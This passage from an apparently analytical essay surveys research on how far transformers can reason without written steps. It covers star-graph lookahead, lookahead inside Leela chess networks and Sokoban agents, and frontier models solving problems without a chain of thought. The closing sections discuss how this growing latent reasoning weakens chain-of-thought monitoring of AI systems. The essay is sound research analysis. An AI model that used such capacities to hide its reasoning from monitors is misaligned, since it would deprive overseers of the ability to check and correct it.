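Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is mainly in discovering a method when only the final answer is rewarded, and much less in carrying it out. In their account, Saparov and colleagues succeeded because the mixture of lookaheads works as a curriculum, in which graphs with a lookahead of two teach the first steps and each longer lookahead needs only a little more of the same computation.

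The best evidence for this comes from a further experiment in which Xu and colleagues first taught the small transformer to write the path backwards, then removed the written nodes from its training data one at a time until only the answer was left. With two branches, it could then solve six-edge graphs perfectly in a single pass. So weights that solve six-edge graphs exist for this network, even though it finds only three-edge solutions without this training method. With three or more branches, the method got no further than three edges, so finding the right weights isn't the only obstacle for a network this small.

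### Is the mixture what matters?

The comparison between the two sets of experiments is less clear, because they differ in several ways at once:

| | Saparov and colleagues | Xu and colleagues' small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Lookaheads in training | 1 to 20, mixed | One length per network |
| Training graphs | 883 million, newly generated | 100,000, reused for up to 500 rounds |
| Graph shapes | Many | Stars with a fixed number of branches |
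| Attention | To all tokens | To earlier tokens only |
| Layers | 6 | 8 |

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) tested some of these differences separately. Eight-layer decoders failed even after training on 100 million newly generated star graphs, all with two branches of four edges, so reusing a small dataset is not the main cause of the failure. The direction of attention matters. Decoders could learn the task when the prompt listed each branch's edges in order from the start outwards, because information then only had to flow forwards through the text.

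Mixing branch lengths also made the task learnable with the edges in random order, as did either picking the goal from anywhere along a branch or hiding some of the earlier nodes in the answer during training. Frydenlund argues that all these changes help by letting the network practise on parts of the problem, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' reading. However, none of the changes kept working as the branches became longer and more numerous.

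In another of Frydenlund's experiments, networks first had to list the two ends of every branch. This requires following each branch to its end, but not choosing between branches. The networks learned which nodes were first and which were last, but they usually could not match each branch's first node to its last, and only 4 of 80 runs went on to solve the task. Following a chain without seeing the intermediate nodes seems to be harder than choosing between branches.

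*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a similar gap for a related task, applying *k* permutations of *N* items in a row. The proof covers statistical-query learners, which rely on averages over the data, much as gradient descent does. Such a learner needs *N*^Ω(*k*) examples if it is trained only on final answers and has polynomial computing time. A curriculum of one step, then two, four, eight and so on reduces this to a polynomial in *N* and *k*. The transformer needs only O(log *k*) layers, and each stage of the curriculum trains it to perform one more doubling.

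Changing what the network predicts can also help it learn. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict the next two tokens at once. On star graphs with two four-edge branches, accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, even though the network still wrote one token at a time when tested. They studied why in a two-layer model with two-edge branches, where the second token is the goal itself. Predicting that token teaches the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer then only has to follow one edge back. Ordinary next-token training mixes the training signals for the two layers.

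This method failed on star graphs with five branches and paths of length five in the experiments of *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), while networks trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved the task perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict their own next internal state, and these solved every star graph in the test.

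The three-edge ceiling thus applies to small networks that predict one token at a time and train on a single length. Some large language models already train differently. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used multi-token prediction.

Little theory addresses whether training finds lookahead. Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient descent can teach a two-layer network depth-first search that works on unseen graphs. But the network learns from written search traces, and its first layer is fixed in advance. They did not prove that training finds their deeper constructions.

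### How depth pays off when every step has a label

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, quadrupling the number of layers made no difference. Merrill and Sabharwal found a strong effect of depth on another task, tracking five objects through a series of shuffles. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. They recorded the longest sequence on which each network was still at least 95% accurate and kept the best of several runs for each size.

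For networks with 6 to 24 layers and a width of 512, the relation between the number of layers *d* and the length *n* was close to

*d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8.

Doubling the length took about five more layers. By this formula, six layers are enough for about 23 shuffles and 24 layers for about 310. A 24-layer network that applied one shuffle per layer could handle only 24, so the deeper networks must have combined many shuffles in parallel. They also did better than the hand-built construction for regular languages, which is guaranteed to handle only 16 symbols with 24 layers but makes no errors.

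Extra width helped far less. For six-layer networks with widths from 128 to 1,024, the fit was

*n* = 7.2 log₂ *w* − 41.7,

where *w* is the width. Doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. If the formula held that far, a six-layer network would need a width of more than 10¹⁴ to match the 24-layer one.

The training labels probably explain why depth helped here but not on star graphs. Merrill and Sabharwal gave the network the correct arrangement after every shuffle, so each long sequence also contained all the shorter problems. The network could learn to track two shuffles, then four, gradually using its extra layers. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, training rewarded even a deeper network only when it got the whole chain right.

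### From toy graphs to policies trained on rich data

These experiments show that gradient descent can find an efficient parallel method of looking ahead, and that it can train a six-layer transformer to look 20 edges ahead. They also show that the number of layers does not reliably indicate how much lookahead a network has learned.

The implications of the star-graph results for a policy that learns from games or human text are less clear. Xu and colleagues describe star graphs as a lower bound on difficulty, because the solution method is simple and there are no misleading patterns. They argue that models that fail on star graphs may also be unable to discover deep plans elsewhere without writing down their steps. But the absence of patterns also removes the partial credit that richer data can give, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that denser signals might get around the bottleneck. Frydenlund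 is more sceptical and warns against using graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

Chess data contains both one-move captures and long combinations, so it resembles Saparov and colleagues' mixture more than a set of graphs with one fixed length. A chess network can learn to account for the reply to its move before it learns to account for the move after that. The ceilings of three to seven edges therefore do not limit how far ahead such a network could learn to look.

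Rich data also has disadvantages. Heuristics that need no lookahead may leave little training signal for learning lookahead, as the Clever Hans cheat does. Positions that need long lookahead may also be rare. Saparov and colleagues' network had enough layers for a lookahead of 20, but it failed at five when trained on ordinary random graphs because long lookaheads are rare in them.

The graph experiments also involve a different computation from chess. In all of them, the prompt lists every edge and no opponent interferes, so even a network that had learned path merging perfectly could not apply it directly to a line of play.

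## Lookahead found inside game-playing networks

Chess networks learn from much richer data than star graphs. Their playing strength shows how much they have learned from the engines that produced the data. Researchers have to examine and alter a network's internal vectors to find out whether it represents future moves.

### Playing strength without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on evaluations from Stockfish, which had fifty milliseconds to evaluate each legal move. In a tournament among engines, networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters were rated 2025, 2259 and 2299, while Stockfish, with the same time limit, was rated 2711. By the usual rating formula, the largest network would score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish. It also failed on 4.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 0.2% for Stockfish.

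The team first published this work as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a title based on the largest network's rating against humans on Lichess. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster". They point out that online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

Adding layers helped only up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues tested smaller networks of different depths with the number of parameters held fixed. The networks solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The test had only 1,000 puzzles, so the differences between 8, 16 and 32 layers could be due to chance. The deeper networks were also narrower, so extra layers might still help if the width were not reduced.

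In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) published newer ratings for Leela without search. They fixed the 270-million-parameter transformer at its old rating of 2299, so the two tournaments are roughly comparable.

| Network | Layers | How it chooses a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations | 16 | Scores every legal move | 2299 | 94–95% |
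| Older Leela network (T82) | 15 | One pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Older Leela network (T82) | 15 | Evaluates the position after every legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Newer Leela network (BT4) | 15 | One pass | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Newer Leela network (BT4) | 15 | Evaluates the position after every legal move | 2466 | 97.2% |

T82 is the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. (Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional, but Jenner's group, who worked directly with its weights, describe a transformer.) BT4 has 191 million parameters, compared with 109 million in T82, and it uses 1,024 numbers per square instead of 768 and 32 attention heads per layer instead of 24. Both networks have the same number of layers, so the 82 points BT4 gained as a one-pass policy came from width and training, not depth.

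Evaluating the position after every legal move is an explicit search one move deep, and it adds 92 points for BT4. Miłosz and colleagues instead tried to strengthen the one-pass policy by training BT4 further on games it played against itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 ± 8 points.

### Evidence of future moves in Leela

Jenner and colleagues looked for lookahead in positions where Leela was most likely to need it. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each have one winning first move and a known best continuation. They removed puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those, and puzzles that Leela got wrong, since the researchers wouldn't have known which line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

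In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third move of the line, counting both players' turns. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran Leela on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They then repeated the first run, but at one layer replaced the vector for a single square with the corresponding vector from the altered board. If Leela became much less likely to choose the right move, the original vector must have held information Leela needed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network, so that the test would pick out more than simple heuristics.

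The altered square had the largest effect in the early layers. The destination of the third move became important in the middle layers, and the destination of the first move had the largest effect in the late layers. Patching the third move's destination at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares had an average reduction of 0.55.

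One attention head appears to carry this information back to the first move. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In head 12 of layer 12, the first move's destination square often attends strongly to the third move's destination square. Setting this one weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

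Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found that the attention of 78 of the 360 heads follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's destination, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. In the example, the rook heads would detect what a rook on h4 attacks.

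The third line of evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal vectors. This probe compares the vector at the first move's destination with the vector at every other square and predicts where the third move will end. A second probe predicts where that move starts. Together, the two probes identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of Leela. A probe shows only that information is present, so the patching and attention results are needed to show that Leela uses it.

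### Longer lines and alternative moves

The average effects hide large differences between kinds of puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) groups the puzzles by which moves end on the same square. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the third move goes to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. When all three moves end on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The first two moves end on the same square in 83% of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues selected, but in only 47% of the original set, so their averages mostly describe sacrifices and exchanges.

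Cruz also tested moves further ahead. Patching the fifth move's destination had a strong effect when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that had just moved, and almost none when the fifth move recaptured on the fourth move's square. For seventh moves, Cruz had about 2,200 puzzles, and probe accuracy was low but higher than for an untrained network. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and that this is close to its limit. The evidence for a limit is weaker than the evidence for lookahead, since a simple probe can miss information the network stores in a more complicated form.

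The opponent's moves are harder to find. Cruz used probes to read information about the second and fourth moves, but patching their destination squares had no notable direct effect unless a move by Leela's side ended on the same square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in these puzzles. Another possible explanation is that weakening the opponent's best reply does not make Leela's first move look any worse.

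Cruz tested whether Leela compares several lines or follows only one, using 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Corrupting the squares of one line often led Leela to choose the other. Lin and colleagues found separate computations for competing moves in BT4. They broke the network's activity into simpler features and identified the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. The two sets shared about 13 features in an average position and about 3 when the network strongly preferred one move. When the preference was strong, removing a feature greatly weakened later features that supported the same move but hardly affected those that supported the other.

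BT4 therefore seems to evaluate its candidate moves in parallel. The network's design encourages this, because each move's score depends only on the final vectors at its start and destination squares. The separation between candidates concerns only the first move of each line, so it doesn't show that the network evaluates several replies to each candidate, as a tree search would.

### When the last layers override the solution

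Leela can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (August 2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek used a technique called the logit lens to examine which move T82 would choose if it stopped after each layer. They removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the part of the network that selects the move.

With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, the network would have a rating of 993 after layer 5 and only 1082 after layer 10. The rating then rises to 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 after layer 14. This late rise fits Jenner and colleagues' finding that information about the third move reaches the first move's square in layer 12. However, the ratings may understate what the middle layers have computed, because the move-selecting part was trained to use only the final vectors.

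In many puzzles, the correct move was the network's first choice at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

Sandmann and colleagues' tests for lookahead gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles, which suggests that the middle layers did not find the correct moves in forgotten puzzles just by luck. Luck would be the simplest explanation, since early layers favour greedy captures and more than three-quarters of the correct moves in these puzzles are captures. But the third move's destination still mattered in forgotten puzzles, and probes predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the single attention weight in layer 12 also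 had a large effect. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles where patching had revealed lookahead and that move was still first just before the final layer.

The last layer then reverses the choice. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads after the final attention step, so the change comes in the last feed-forward step. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the forcing one. The network's value head, a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, still rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move played in 97% of cases.

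Sandmann and colleagues attribute the reversal to a learned preference for safe play. They tested this by adding a vector at layer 13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same change raised the solve rate on a general set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. But the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general preference for aggressive moves, which often solve puzzles, rather than from restoring solutions the network had already found.

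The preference for safety may still be useful in ordinary games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 only on puzzles, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. A network can therefore look further ahead than its moves suggest, or less far.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Unlike fixed-depth transformers, recurrent networks can repeat the same computation before they act. Several studies have examined them in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

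In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained a network whose three recurrent layers run three times before every move. It learned from rewards in the game, without imitating a search program. After training, it solved more levels when the researchers gave it extra computation steps before it had to act.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found the plans behind this behaviour by training probes to predict, from each square's vector, whether the network would push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes for the boxes. The network built these routes over successive steps, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced routes that did not work. Altering the internal plan changed the network's actions. During training,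 the plans appeared at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that such a network sometimes walks in circles before a difficult decision, which gives it additional steps to plan.

The Sokoban network runs its three layers three times per move, which gives nine layers in series. It also carries its internal state forward, so a plan can develop through 180 layers over 20 moves, whereas Leela starts afresh on every move. Because the network reuses the same layers, like a looped transformer, it has to learn only once how to extend a plan. Planning is also easier in Sokoban in one respect, because no opponent can interfere with the route.

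### Observed lookahead and the number of layers

The evidence that T82 looks ahead is strong at three moves, depends on the kind of position at five, and is weak at seven. The lookahead budget also gave seven moves for a hypothetical 16-layer policy that spends two layers on each move, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Cruz found that the same head in layer 12 matters for the third, fifth and seventh moves. If this head passes information about all of them to the first move, the network does not work backwards one move at a time, and its lookahead need not be proportional to its number of layers.

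Checkmates test longer lines. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often BT4 plays a forced mate to the end, with a new forward pass at each of its turns. The last column below is a rough estimate of how often it finds the first move. It is each score divided by the score for mates one turn shorter. This assumes that the position after the first move and the reply is a typical shorter mate.

| Forced mate in | Length, counting both players' moves | Solved completely | First move found (estimate) |
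|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75% |

Accuracy falls steadily, with no sudden drop at seven moves or anywhere else. If the network relied entirely on exact calculation up to a fixed horizon, accuracy would fall sharply beyond it. But the first move of a long mate is often a check or a sacrifice near the king, which a heuristic can find. The scores therefore do not show that BT4 looks nine moves ahead.

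Extra training through self-play, with no added layers, also raised BT4's score on mates in four from 77.2% to about 81%. Most of the newly solved puzzles had been near misses. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the solution was its second choice. At least for the newly solved puzzles, BT4 already had enough layers to find the right move.

### From lookahead to search

Jenner and colleagues showed that a network can learn to use information about future moves, but they selected positions that favour lookahead and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. A quiet position with several reasonable moves has no single line to test for, so nobody knows how often lookahead affects Leela's choice of move over a whole game.

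Leela could also represent a future move without having found it by search. It might recognise a pattern in which a knight sacrifice opens a file for the rook, and recall both moves together. The third move would then be present in its vectors and would affect the first, even though the network had never evaluated other third moves. The results for the piece heads count against pure recall, because they suggest that Leela computes what a piece would do from its future square. But Leela could still be checking only one remembered line. To demonstrate a tree search, researchers would have to show that Leela represents several replies to the same candidate move and that the best of them determines the candidate's score.

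The network may also do more lookahead than these methods detect. Jenner et al. and Cruz looked mainly at the destination squares of moves, and the network could store plans elsewhere. It may also spread one function over several layers, so that removing a single part has little effect. Lin et al. found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that all carried information about a bishop's control of the same square. Blocking that information in all three lowered the probability of a mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%, while pushing the same features further in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.7%.

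Finally, each test starts from a line of play that the researchers already know. If Leela evaluates a move and rejects it after finding a refutation, probes trained on the best continuation will not detect this.

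## What frontier language models solve without written reasoning

Jenner and colleagues could patch Leela's internal vectors because its weights are public. Outside researchers have no such access to the strongest language models, but they can measure what these models solve when prompted to give only the answer, with no written reasoning before it. A numerical answer is at most a few tokens long, so the model gets one forward pass, or a few, to work it out. Testers then rate the problems it solves by how long a person would need.

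### Difficulty in human minutes

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested models without written reasoning on 907 competition problems, mostly from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle-school students. The prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number. With Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also supplied the first word of the reply, "Answer:", so the next token had to begin the answer.

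Familiar test sets were useless for this purpose. Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of the answers right without written reasoning on past papers of the AIME, a selective American high-school math exam, and on similar collections. It did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A model that worked out the answers would do worse on the hard problems, so Greenblatt concluded that Opus 4.5 had seen many of the problems in training. On the new set, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose.

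Greenblatt rated the difficulty of each problem by asking Opus 4.5, with reasoning, how long the median student who qualifies for the AIME would take to solve it. Without reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes when the prompt repeated the question five times. A model's time horizon is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

One of these problems asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the one after that has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, which Opus 4.5 got right. A student probably spends most of the time finding this method, since the calculation is only two multiplications in a row. The time a human needs therefore measures how much useful work a model can do without text, but it is a poor guide to the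 number of dependent steps.

Without written reasoning, models can also fail on problems that are easy for people. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did no better than chance on star graphs with eight-edge branches, which a person with a pencil could probably trace in a minute or two.

### From six minutes to forty

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. Its technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*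 (2026). The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

That is almost a sevenfold increase, or about 2.7 doublings. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but even if the true figures were 20 minutes for Astra and 12 for the earlier models, Astra would still be well ahead. The 6 minutes are also of the same order as Greenblatt's three to four minutes for Opus 4.5, although one estimate is for a strong competition student and the other is for the median AIME qualifier.

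### Recalling one fact to find another

Dependent steps are easier to see in multi-hop questions than in competition problems. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can recall that element 86 is radon.

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* A model may have read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it answers correctly without recalling the year. They therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

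Testing models on invented facts rules out such shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on facts about made-up people and things. Without writing the intermediate answer, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt returned to real facts but combined them in unlikely ways, for example by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Some prompts also included a count from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens.

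| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. At four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and counted any answer returned with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

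Opus 4.5 seems to fail on four-hop questions because it can't reliably recall each fact from its weights at the right moment, rather than because it has too few layers. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, so that each hop only required finding the matching entry, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, provided the prompt repeated the material. The model can therefore do four lookups in a row.

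The order of the layers may be the reason, since the model has to retrieve the second fact in a later layer than the first. Training on ordinary text might store a well-known fact in several layers, while brief fine-tuning on an invented fact might not. This explanation would fit the results of Balesni and colleagues, though their experiment does not test it.

Models do much better when they can recall the facts in parallel. Greenblatt asked for sums such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of these right and Opus 4.5 got 86%. When Greenblatt instead asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two facts, the scores fell to 36% and 7%. The two facts do not depend on each other, but the model must add them before it can look up the element. Models were also better at adding several facts than at following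 the same number of hops on longer questions, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

### What models gain from filler tokens

Early language models got nothing from filler. *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with filler tokens and without them. Claude Opus 3, from 2024, is the earliest model for which Greenblatt found a measurable benefit from repeating the question, and several later models gained more. These are the scores on the competition problems:

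| Model | Question once | Question, then a count to 300 | Question five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |

For Opus 4.5, rows of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as counting. To test whether merely mentioning extra space in the prompt could improve performance, Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that it would get filler tokens and then left them out. It scored 45.8%, almost the same as with neither the announcement nor the tokens. It scored 51.1% when the prompt included the tokens but called them distractors, so the gain comes from the tokens themselves.

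Adding more filler can lower accuracy. On arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 scored 46.8% without filler, 58.7% with a count to 100, and 55.5% with a count to 1,000. Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the question raised it to 68.3%.

*Reading Between the Dots* examines the filler positions in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In both, attention carries information from the question to the filler tokens and from there to the answer. When the researchers replaced the keys and values stored at the filler positions with those from a different question, the models' answers switched to match, so these positions hold results that the models use.

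Filler tokens add no layers, so if a model solves a problem only with filler, it already had enough depth but too few token positions to compute in. Extra positions can help even when the steps of a problem depend on each other. Path doubling uses them to get through a chain in fewer rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions nearly doubled with filler, although each hop depends on the one before. The model may prepare several likely second facts before it has settled on the first, or it may recall the same fact at many positions and combine the results. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

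Repeating the question also lets a decoder process the opening words with the whole question available, because those words in the second copy can attend to the end of the first.

The arithmetic problems give a rough count of the steps involved. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means division rounded down. The expression has six operations, and five of them form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before. Opus 4.5 got nearly half of such problems right in one go, with five to seven operations in each. Greenblatt notes that filler might help only with arithmetic, since the competition problems also contain a lot of it.

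On the competition problems, filler or repetition lengthened the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3 (0.4 doublings) in the models that could use it. The gap between Astra and its predecessors in AISI's tests was far larger, at 2.7 doublings.

### Pretraining and architecture

A language model's first stage of training, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it has learned to do this on text it hasn't seen:

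perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal figures and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in safety standards.

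OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the network after pretraining, has lower perplexity. The link appears to be close. Some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could instead make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

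draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a compilation posted on the forum LessWrong, also finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The post argues that architecture can raise this ability further, and gives Astra's reported looping as an example. It calls on all frontier developers to publish how perplexity relates to time horizon without reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

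The correlation does not establish the mechanism. Base models with lower perplexity often have more parameters, so they store more facts and are wider and usually deeper. They may also have learned methods that make better use of their layers.

Judging by OpenAI's older models, perplexity seems to be only part of the explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the published curve hardly changes over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, Greenblatt's scores without reasoning rose from 16.6% to 27.0% on competition problems and from 10.5% to 25.0% on arithmetic. More than half of each increase came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

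The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects perplexity, and Mowshowitz reports that the company used only a small amount of unseen text for the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement method explains the curve's shape, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Perplexity improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2. AISI's result for Astra comes from a period when pretraining was improving and OpenAI had reportedly also changed the architecture, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the jump from 6 minutes to 40.

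### Explaining the rise

More layers in series would be the simplest explanation, and the one to which a depth bound applies most directly. But Redwood's estimates suggest that depth normally grows much more slowly than the time horizon has. Pachocki's statement leaves open that Astra may be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but we have no way to convert layers into minutes, so we can't say whether that would be enough for a sevenfold increase. A single extra step can matter a great deal, as the drop from 60% to 34% between two and three hops shows. Looping could also help more than the number of layers suggests, because a fact stored in one layer becomes available again each time that layer runs.

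Models may also have learned to use the same layers better. Xu and colleagues' small transformer could solve six-edge graphs with the right weights, but training ordinarily found only three-edge solutions. Opus 4.5 can chain four lookups in its prompt but struggles to chain two or three facts from memory. Depth limits this kind of improvement, but these models seem to have been working well below their limits. The link with perplexity fits this explanation, since more pretraining gives a network more chances to learn a fact or an operation in the layers where it is needed.

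Memorised shortcuts need so little depth that depth bounds don't limit them. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of Greenblatt's results, because the scores fall as problems get harder. Memorised methods are harder to rule out, and it isn't clear that a test should exclude them. A model that has seen many problems about pairing things up may recognise the octopus problem and apply the product of odd numbers without searching for a method, as a student who knows the trick would.

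The gains from filler are the best evidence for parallel methods. Such a method could solve another of Greenblatt's problems, which is to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. A student might spend several minutes testing the 90 candidates one after another, but a network with enough width could test them all in the same few layers and then count the ones that pass (121, 242, 363, 484, 616, 737, 858 and 979). With 900 candidates it would need ten times the width but almost no extra depth. Opus 4.5 got this problem wrong, so a model has not necessarily learned a shallow solution just because one exists.

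A problem that takes a student 40 minutes does not necessarily require a deep computation, because the chain of steps that must follow one another may be quite short. People do most of their thinking one step at a time, even when the steps don't depend on each other, and they spend much of that time on approaches that fail. A network that recognises the right approach skips those failures, and one that doesn't can still try several approaches in parallel.

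Depth matters when every known method for solving a problem requires a long chain of steps and the network has no stored answer to use instead. Tests that lengthen only the chain come closest to measuring this. On two such tests, multi-hop recall and star graphs, the models of late 2025 and early 2026 had trouble even with fairly short chains.
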